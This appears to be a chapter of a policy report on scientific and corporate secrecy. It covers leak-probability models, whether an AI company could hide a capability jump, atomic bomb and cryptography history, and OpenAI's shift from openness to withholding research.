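Grimes assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out. He then calculated the lowest yearly chance of a leak per person that would produce this result, which was about four in a million for the first two cases and 245 in a million for the FBI. The table uses the simple formula above to show the chance of keeping a secret for three years.

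| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 50 people know | 1,500 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's estimate for PRISM) | 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's estimate for the FBI) | 96% | 33% |
| 0.1% (invented) | 86% | 1% |

Grimes used a different formula, in which the chance of a leak within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Here *φ* is meant to be the average number of leaks in a year, but his expression for it can never exceed 1, however many people know the secret. The formula therefore gives even a secret known to everyone on Earth at least a 37% chance of lasting a year. For small groups it hardly differs from the simple formula, but for 1,500 people and a *p* of 0.1%, it gives a 10% chance of three years' secrecy, while the simple one gives 1%.

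Critics found other faults. In the first version of the model, the chance that a secret had already leaked could fall as the people who knew it died, although nobody can undo a leak. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation and said that his conclusions still held because they assumed a constant number of people. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also considered the calculation flawed. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) added that Grimes's input values would be unsupportable even if the equations were right.

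Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, explained why the values are so doubtful. Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as people who knew about PRISM, though the real number was surely much smaller. If only 300 knew, his method would give a leak rate 100 times higher, about 0.04% a year. Grimes chose large numbers deliberately, to make his estimate of *p* as low as possible. But he also studied only secrets that came out. Including the ones that never did would lower the rate, but nobody can count them. The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

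Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who objected that the people who revealed the three secrets had not taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen thought this only partly weakened the model, because these people worked for the institutions involved. The objection matters for AI projects because their leaders may need to worry about an accountant or cooling engineer who finds out by accident, as well as the researchers they have told.

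A leak doesn't always end a secret project. Hagen points out that the public often ignores confessions because it can't tell true ones from false ones. He also cites the philosopher David Coady, who says that many secrets have to last only until a plan has succeeded. A company that wants to be first with a new model may need secrecy for only a few months.

### A secret advance inside a known company

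A company might be able to hide a sudden jump in what its AI can do, even if its data centres are well known. Suppose its newest model can do most of the company's research, and the company keeps the model for its own use. It can run the model on some of the computers it already uses to serve customers, so no builder or chip supplier learns anything new.

If AI systems do most of the work, fewer people have to know about the project. In the leak model, 50 people have a 98% chance of keeping the secret for six months, and even 1,500 have a 47% chance. Both results use the same invented *p*, a 0.1% chance per year that each person leaks. The company could pay its bills by continuing to sell weaker models. It might want secrecy because it fears that rivals would speed up, that spies would try to steal the model or that the government would take control.

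But an event this important might make people much more willing to speak. If *p* rose to 1%, 50 people would have a 78% chance of keeping the secret for six months, and 1,500 would have almost no chance. The company could reduce the number who knew the full story, but employees would still notice if much of the research no longer needed them.

Sceptics also doubt that the jump would be sudden. If AI improves steadily, other companies will soon have something similar, and outsiders can judge roughly what an unreleased model can do from the released ones. A company that held back its best model would also lose customers to competitors and might find it harder to raise money. The three leading companies' released models scored nearly the same in early 2026, which supports the sceptics, though a company hiding a jump would not have released its best model.

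Outsiders might try to find a company with a hidden project by comparing the computing power it owns with the amount its customers use. A large difference would suggest that the company was using the rest itself. Epoch AI's data give a rough idea of what a site could run, but outsiders don't know exactly how much computing each customer request takes. Companies also run large experiments in normal times, so heavy internal use wouldn't show anything unusual.

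A whistleblower could be more informative, but would have to persuade people who have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. Test results, internal messages or examples of the model's work would be more convincing than a statement that the company had made a breakthrough. Outsiders would still need time to check this evidence, and they might have only a few months.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies regularly publish how far they have automated their own research. Experts could then follow the trend before any jump occurred. A dishonest company could publish false figures, but it would have to keep them consistent with what hundreds of employees could see. If a company stopped publishing monthly reports, outsiders would also have reason to ask why.

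## What do the atomic bomb project and cryptography show about secret research?

Governments have opened many of their files on two secret research efforts of the last century: the project that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and a small British effort in the 1970s that invented a new form of cryptography, the science of secret codes. Historians can now compare what each one hid with what outsiders found out anyway. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) looked to the bomb's history for hints about AI and other powerful technologies, but cautioned against treating it as an exact guide. The bomb's builders were at war and knew they were making a weapon, while he expected companies and open academic groups to play a larger part in the new technologies.

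### Szilard's appeal of 1939

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause more splits, the result would be a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he had suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and the idea of keeping science secret was alien to them.

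*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next. In New York he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy, so the French learned only that they had a competitor. No cable came in the following weeks, and in March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

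Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing that month and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. German troops had just occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller pressed for secrecy, and Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. On 31 March the group cabled a complete plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future results, and Niels Bohr agreed to the plan despite his doubts.

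Joliot-Curie cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, but his team also had practical reasons. They expected to lose credit to anyone who broke the agreement, and without credit they might not get money to develop nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep the agreement, which was unprecedented and, as far as they knew, promoted by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. An American news release had also wrongly reported that a Washington team had already announced their result.

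On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and by the end of the month the German war office had started a secret project.

An AI company would have similar worries about credit and funding to the French team's. A pact among AI laboratories would also fail if one important member refused, and there are more laboratories to persuade than there were in 1939. Weart found that only two groups were running the decisive experiment early that year, though each thought it had many competitors. He thought the French might have taken the secrecy plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

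### The voluntary system of 1940

After war began in Europe, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to organise secrecy. He proposed extra pay for physicists who were not yet well known, because they would lose the most by not publishing. The committee did almost nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral attending one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

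Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could make the element later named plutonium, and that this element would undergo fission. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. The Berkeley researchers hadn't connected their work with fission.

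Scientists protested from as far away as Britain, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a solution. He chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council and, on his own initiative, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers related to fission before printing them. His committee would approve harmless papers for publication and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research.

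The date protected a researcher's claim to have been first, which Joliot-Curie's team had feared losing. The fall of France also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. No comparable emergency exists that nearly all AI researchers recognize. They can also post papers online without going through a journal, so a committee like Breit's would have far less control.

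The scientists who started the secrecy also lost control of it. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that control passed from individuals to the journals, then to civilian officials and, by 1943, to the army. Nearly everyone involved expected the secrecy to end soon after the war. The Berkeley researchers who discovered plutonium sent their findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details appeared only after the war, according to Bernstein in *Secrets*. Many other bomb secrets never came out officially. Science for the People quotes Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* on the irony that the first promoters of nuclear secrecy were scientists who considered it "anathema to their interests".

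### Did the graphite measurement mislead Germany?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily. Graphite, a form of carbon, is cheap and plentiful, but it works only if it absorbs very few neutrons. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make a graphite reactor look possible. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the number secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who administered their group, took Szilard's side.

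In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured carbon's neutron absorption in Heidelberg as 7.5 millibarns and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water, which is rare, and never obtained enough. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data:

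| Material | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor, 1942 | 4.1 |
| Speer graphite, United States, 1942 | 4.5 |
| AGX graphite, United States, 1942 | 5.5 |
| Siemens graphite tested by Bothe, 1941 | 7.7 |

Bothe's figure for pure carbon was wrong, but he was right that German graphite was impractical. The graphite contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. American manufacturers had unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany was short even of ordinary coke for making steel. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen identified the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Park and colleagues also argue that Fermi's low figure was almost certainly a lucky result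 of errors in his method.

The secret was also incomplete. Ord reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but that apparently no one who needed it noticed. The Soviets didn't use it at first either, because they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and graphite, which would have required enriched uranium.

Fermi's number might still have made the Germans look for purer carbon sooner, but they could have done little with the number without the coke and the army's support. MIRI commissioned a study of Szilard from Katja Grace, partly for its lessons about AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she similarly judged that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. In AI, too, a training method is of little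 use to a rival without the chips to try it.

### How silence became a signal

In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for papers on fission. Linda Hall Library says he found none from Britain, the United States or Germany in two years. He concluded that the missing authors were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The New York Review of Books points out that Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941, when most of the physicists moved to other war work. American physicists might likewise have moved to radar, so the lack of papers alone didn't prove that a bomb project existed. Flerov was right about the Americans, but the German project was small and the army had just given it up.

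Nobody knows whether Stalin read the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. He had other information by the time he approved a small project on 28 September 1942. The historian David Holloway says in the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that a spy gave Moscow a secret British report in October 1941. According to the report, a bomb would need about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and could be ready in two to three years. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report for months. The Wilson Center attributes Stalin's decision to both the scientists and the intelligence reports.

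The Americans revealed another secret by deleting it from a published report. They released the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project that left out certain technical details, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. The first printing mistakenly included a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission interfere with the chain reaction, and the editors removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and, Ord says, learned from the change that the problem was important.

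Competitors can learn from an AI company's silence in the same way. When a company stops publishing on a subject after years of doing so, attentive readers learn where to look. Silence reveals less if the company has never published. The inference is weaker now that many companies withhold papers on many subjects.

Ord considers the feasibility of the atomic bomb one of the most important secrets, because governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might never work. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work, and Stalin then turned a modest Soviet project into a crash programme. An AI company that sells a new ability likewise proves to its rivals that the ability is possible.

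### Recruiting for Los Alamos

The American project spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, about $30 billion in 2016 money. Vannevar Bush, who had pushed it into production in late 1942, had expected it to cost $400 million. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and about 500,000 worked on it at some point. Most of the money went on factories to produce uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, accounted for only 4% of the spending.

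Most of those workers learned what they had been making only when the United States announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes the project's strict compartmentalisation, which kept the number of people who could have revealed the bomb's design far below 500,000. The project had far fewer scientists, between 6,000 and 10,000 by one estimate. Ord argues that scientists were scarcer than money, because radar and other war projects needed them too.

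The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, began recruiting physicists around the end of 1942. Many already worked on parts of the problem at Berkeley, Chicago or Princeton, so he could speak to them fairly freely. He could tell others why the work mattered and what kind of physics it involved, but not much about the location or the design. He was asking recruits to move their families to an isolated site for an unknown period, and they could not tell friends where they were. Support staff might be told little more than the address of a post office box in Santa Fe.

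Groves originally wanted the scientists to become army officers. Oppenheimer was willing, but Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists from the radar laboratory at MIT, objected. They thought that scientists would struggle to correct each other's mistakes if one outranked the other, and that the army's control over security would cost the laboratory its independence. They also warned that many of the people Oppenheimer wanted wouldn't come. In February 1943, Groves and the project's scientific leaders agreed as a compromise that the laboratory would begin as a civilian organisation and its scientists would receive commissions later, when the dangerous large-scale work started. Bacher accepted his post with a letter of resignation that would take effect on the day the army took over, but the army never did.

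Groves also wanted to compartmentalise work inside the laboratory, but Oppenheimer argued that the physics, chemistry and engineering problems depended on each other too closely. The laboratory opened in April 1943 with lectures that explained the whole project to its scientific staff, and later held a regular colloquium where they discussed each other's problems. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it. In return, the staff accepted a fence, censored mail and travel restrictions, but Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, resigned after about six weeks, largely over Groves's security rules.

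The early discussions helped save the plutonium bomb. During the first lectures, Seth Neddermeyer suggested implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the bomb's core from all sides. Most of his colleagues thought a simpler design would work. In 1944 they found that plutonium from the reactors would start its chain reaction too early in that design, and implosion became essential. A laboratory that shared less information between its groups might have found the same answer, but Neddermeyer would have had fewer chances to hear about the problem or argue for his solution.

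AI companies also need scarce specialists, and they can copy Oppenheimer's approach of telling staff nearly everything and outsiders very little. But they have less to offer in return. Many of his recruits feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and physicists then expected to join a war project. An AI company can't censor its employees' letters, and a researcher who dislikes the rules can move to a competitor. It doesn't need government funding, but it may have to raise money from investors who want to see its accounts, which the public never demanded of Groves.

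### What Klaus Fuchs passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and committed communist, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with a group of British scientists. The Americans relied largely on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. He worked on the theory of implosion and attended the discussions that Oppenheimer had fought for. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed written description of the plutonium bomb, including the arrangement of its explosives and the dimensions of important parts.

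A review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* says that the Soviet Union tested "Fuchs's recipe" on 29 August 1949. According to the historian Houghton, American experts had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. Fuchs may not account for the whole difference, because the experts might have been wrong even without him. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb by themselves, though more slowly. In 1941 they had used a paper that Rudolf Peierls published openly in Britain to calculate that 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, would be enough for a bomb.

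The Soviet Union urgently needed uranium in 1945, and spies couldn't supply it. A Soviet mission found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which the programme's scientific head said saved about a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 miners and other workers in Eastern Europe. Stolen designs shortened the research, but the Soviet Union still had to do most of this work.

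Compartmentalisation would probably have reduced what one spy could learn, but also hindered the research. AI companies face the same choice, but they can lose more in a single theft. Soviet engineers learned how to build a bomb from Fuchs's notes, but they still needed four years and a vast industry to do it. A thief who copies a model's weights has a finished product that runs on chips anyone can rent. In September 1945, Bush told President Truman that the country couldn't keep scientific secrets from the Soviet Union without also keeping them from most American scientists.

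### Inventing public-key cryptography twice

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they didn't need to. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. Ellis had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. Soon afterwards, Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel.

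Cocks's method uses prime numbers. In a small example of a closely related version, the receiver chooses the primes 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 together with a second number, 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The receiver has a secret number, 7, derived from the two primes. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the secret number, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with ordinary computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

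GCHQ kept the discoveries secret and made little use of them. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, who knew nothing of the British work, published the general idea and a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a method essentially the same as Cocks's. Their method became known as RSA and later helped make online shopping and banking possible. GCHQ acknowledged its discoveries only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

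GCHQ therefore kept the secret for 27 years, but was alone in having the idea for only about six. Ord's dates for the atomic bomb show that the delay before rivals found an idea could be much shorter:

| Idea | First group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction through fission | Several physicists, early 1939 | Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer thought of it independently within about a week |
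| Bomb made from plutonium | United States, May 1940 | Germany in July 1940 and Britain in early 1941; the Soviet Union learned of it from spies in 1943 |
| Lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice inside a reactor | United States, July 1939 | The Soviet Union in 1943, after a hint from spies; Germany first tried it in February 1945 |
| Public-key encryption | Britain, 1970 | United States, 1976 |

Secrecy gained almost no time when a published discovery had made the next step obvious, but it gained years when competitors had settled on a worse design, as the Germans did with their reactors, or when few people were looking for the answer. An AI company can't easily tell which case applies to its own discovery. But many well-funded groups now study how to train models, so keeping a method secret will probably gain little time if the method is close to published work.

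The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to slow the spread of the new cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that publishing such work might violate arms export law. Hellman presented his group's research despite the warning, and the agency said the employee had acted on his own. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but lifted it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for a way to review papers before publication, and in 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended a voluntary system. Some researchers submitted their papers, but open research continued to grow.

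Breit's system had also been voluntary, and it had worked within weeks. His colleagues shared his fear of Germany and wanted to keep its physicists in ignorance. Cryptographers in the 1970s mostly thought that businesses and private citizens needed better codes, and many distrusted the NSA, which might prefer weak ones. AI researchers disagree about whether publication is dangerous, so a voluntary review would probably get a mixed response. It would also miss much of the most advanced work, which companies already keep secret for commercial reasons. A government today may have to ask a company what it has discovered, whereas the NSA could read the research that worried it in journals.

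## How did the leading laboratories go from publishing to withholding?

For most of the 2000s and 2010s, anyone could follow machine learning by reading what researchers published, as the NSA had done with cryptography. In 2001 forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in protest at its restricted access and backed a free rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Researchers also posted drafts online before peer review, and many included their code.

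Companies also shared their work. In November 2015, Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks. It lost little, because outsiders improved the software for free and students who had learned to use it were ready to work at Google. Universities could still repeat most published experiments, so a company that shared its ideas could expect some useful ones in return. In December 2015, OpenAI's founders promised to be even more open.

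### What OpenAI's founders promised

Sam Altman never planned for OpenAI to publish everything. In May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he suggested to Elon Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff could still earn as much as at a start-up. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In June Altman wrote that the founders would keep discussing which work to open-source. In November he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

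When OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, its founders announced that they would encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, share any patents with the world, and collaborate freely with other institutions. The legal founding document was more cautious. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quotes its commitment to open-source technology "for the public benefit when applicable".

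The founders wrote the announcement largely to attract researchers. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk in November that it should appeal to the research community, or at least to the people OpenAI wanted to hire. Brockman thought a neutral group that collaborated widely had the best chance of becoming a leading research institution. Musk also wanted the public on OpenAI's side, but three days before the launch he wrote that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent.

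OpenAI couldn't match its competitors' pay. It offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, and added $100,000 the day after the launch because DeepMind was making them large counteroffers. They also received 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. Brockman reported in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

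Openness can't explain all of this sacrifice in pay. The median PhD candidate in Sauermann and Roach's survey wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing, but Facebook's offer was more than four times OpenAI's salary. The founding researchers also believed in the mission and wanted to work with each other. But Brockman noticed that Apple, which still kept its researchers' work secret, was offering people $550,000 in cash and that, as far as he could tell, nobody good was accepting. Brockman was a competitor repeating what he had heard, but Apple changed its rule before the end of the year.

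### Hassabis's objection and Sutskever's answer

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was not a "panacea" for safety and might make the world more dangerous. He recommended a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?" and asked for Musk's counterarguments. OpenAI concealed the sender's name when it published the exchange in 2024, but the trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows it. Hassabis's argument needed an answer even though he had a commercial interest in the question. His company had been competing with OpenAI for researchers three weeks earlier.

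Musk forwarded the email to the other founders, and Sutskever summarised the blog post's reasoning. In a hard takeoff, AI improves so quickly that the first project to reach that stage leaves all the others behind. If that happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could use everything OpenAI had published, skip the safety work and finish first.

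Sutskever didn't dispute this. He wrote that OpenAI should start being less open as it came closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

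Sutskever's plan answers Hassabis only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close to building AI, and if its earlier papers haven't already given away enough for others to build it. He didn't say what ability or date would end the open period, or how everyone would benefit. A company might satisfy his definition by giving AI away, selling it cheaply or sharing its profits, and these would produce very different organisations.

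In March 2016 a fact checker for the magazine *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that sharing was best in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the answer, which did not mention recruitment.

### When computers became the main constraint

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, that these came from top people, and that large computer clusters played a smaller part. If he was right, an organisation with little money could compete by attracting the best researchers, and publishing helped to attract them.

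By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about computing power. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, he estimated that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Previously, a company with many computers could run more experiments than a university, but couldn't run a much larger one in the same time. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, so he thought a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to compete.

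In July, while OpenAI was training an AI to play the video game Dota 2, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. The new processors would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Donors could still have paid for that, but Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially and thought AGI might need almost $10 billion of hardware.

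Donations on that scale were unlikely. Musk gave a total of $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017. In a message quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, one of Musk's associates reported that Altman had mentioned a possible $100 million more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. That would have been 1% of Sutskever's $10 billion figure.

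Sutskever still described the number of smart people trying out ideas as a bottleneck, and wanted to increase OpenAI's staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. But he considered funding the biggest requirement outside its direct control.

Once money was OpenAI's main constraint, publishing brought in less of what it needed and risked greater losses. Unlike a donor who wants the whole world to have AI, an investor may lose part of the expected profit when another laboratory copies a method. The audience had also changed, because few students can repeat an experiment that needs thousands of processors. The readers who gain most are companies with as many processors as the laboratory that published the work.

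Musk also wanted change for security reasons. In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at some unknown later date. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 after the founders failed to agree on who would control the company. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, capping investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

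### From the charter to GPT-4

When OpenAI released its charter in April 2018, it was still publishing most of its research, but it expected to publish less in the future because of safety and security concerns. It planned to put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards. The charter gave no commercial reason for withholding research, although the founders had been discussing a for-profit company since the summer of 2017.

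OpenAI put the charter into practice with GPT-2 in February 2019. It withheld the largest version for nine months, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, and released smaller versions in the meantime. It also gave selected outside researchers early access. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for a version less than a quarter of its size. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

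OpenAI also built software that recognised about 95% of the texts written by the largest version of GPT-2, but said it wasn't accurate enough to use alone. If GPT-2 had written 1% of a million messages, and the software misjudged 5% of GPT-2's messages and 5% of those written by people, it would correctly flag 9,500 messages and wrongly flag 49,500.

By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model. The lack of evidence doesn't show whether the delay helped. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals, or they may have used it without anyone noticing. The delay was also shorter than OpenAI had intended. In August, two young researchers from Brown University had already released their own copy of the largest version, made with about $50,000 of computing. They could do this because OpenAI had published the method.

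In 2020, OpenAI published a long paper on the method behind GPT-3 but withheld the model's weights. Customers could use the model only by sending requests to OpenAI's computers, so the company could charge for each request and cut off anyone who misused the model.

In March 2023 OpenAI stopped explaining its method as well. It described GPT-4's abilities, limitations and safety testing but, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), left out the architecture, parameter count, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Sutskever told *The Verge* that competition mattered more at that point, though he expected safety to overtake it. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so openly. His 2016 email suggests this was a smaller change of mind than it sounds, since he already expected the sharing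 to stop.

The two reasons are hard to separate. If rivals cut back on safety when they are close behind, as in the racing models, then helping a rival is dangerous, and a company can present almost any trade secret as a precaution. But a company worried only about danger would have less reason to hide details that help nobody build a model, such as how much energy the training used, and it would let independent experts see the rest. OpenAI did say it planned to give further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of disclosure.

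Other companies also became more secretive. Google DeepMind and Meta tightened their rules on publication, which annoyed some of their researchers.

### What the trial settled

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund and that OpenAI had abandoned open source. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything or remain a nonprofit forever, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sutskever testified that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

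On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the deadlines, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim (International Business Times Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). It did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. His core claims remain untested (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested*).

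The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to be open. The trial did add to the public evidence, including Hassabis's name on the 2016 email. It also drew attention to OpenAI's 2022 decision to remove the aim of open-sourcing its technology from its founding certificate. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, a reporter's notes from the courtroom, the defence said OpenAI made the change because it didn't want to speed up its competitors. This could be a commercial reason, a safety reason or both.

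OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy also pointed out that Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, as a for-profit business. She argued that if he had really believed AGI needed an open-source nonprofit, he would have founded one. That is a fair argument about Musk's beliefs, but it has no bearing on what OpenAI's other founders led recruits and the public to expect.

### Was the openness only a recruiting tactic?

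TheWrap concluded from Sutskever's email that OpenAI's openness had mostly been a way to recruit. Musk's and Brockman's comments on the launch announcement fit that view. The timing of OpenAI's move to secrecy also fits, since by 2023 the company was famous, paid very well and could recruit without giving its methods away.

Other evidence suggests that the openness was sincere but temporary. Altman was already discussing what to open-source in June 2015, when the founders had no researchers to impress. In February 2016 Musk privately told Brockman that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later, he wrote in reply to a press enquiry that they had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI. Sutskever was answering a question about danger, and he expected to withhold research when it became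 dangerous, a reasonable policy for someone who accepted Hassabis's argument.

OpenAI had no product to protect when it delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model, and the delay is hard to explain as a recruiting tactic because many researchers it might have wanted to hire accused it of exaggerating the danger. Its later decisions to withhold could reflect either safety concerns or commercial interest, because the models became more capable and more valuable at the same time. Its motive for returning to open weights in August 2025, with gpt-oss-120b, is also unclear. OpenAI may have wanted to share the technology, but it also had a business reason to offer programmers an alternative to free Chinese models.

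The emails are an incomplete record. OpenAI and Musk each had reasons to release particular messages, and VentureBeat reported in 2024 that OpenAI first published Sutskever's to defend itself. The thread contains no answer from Altman or Brockman, and a single sentence from one founder and a one-word reply from another aren't enough to show what everyone wanted.

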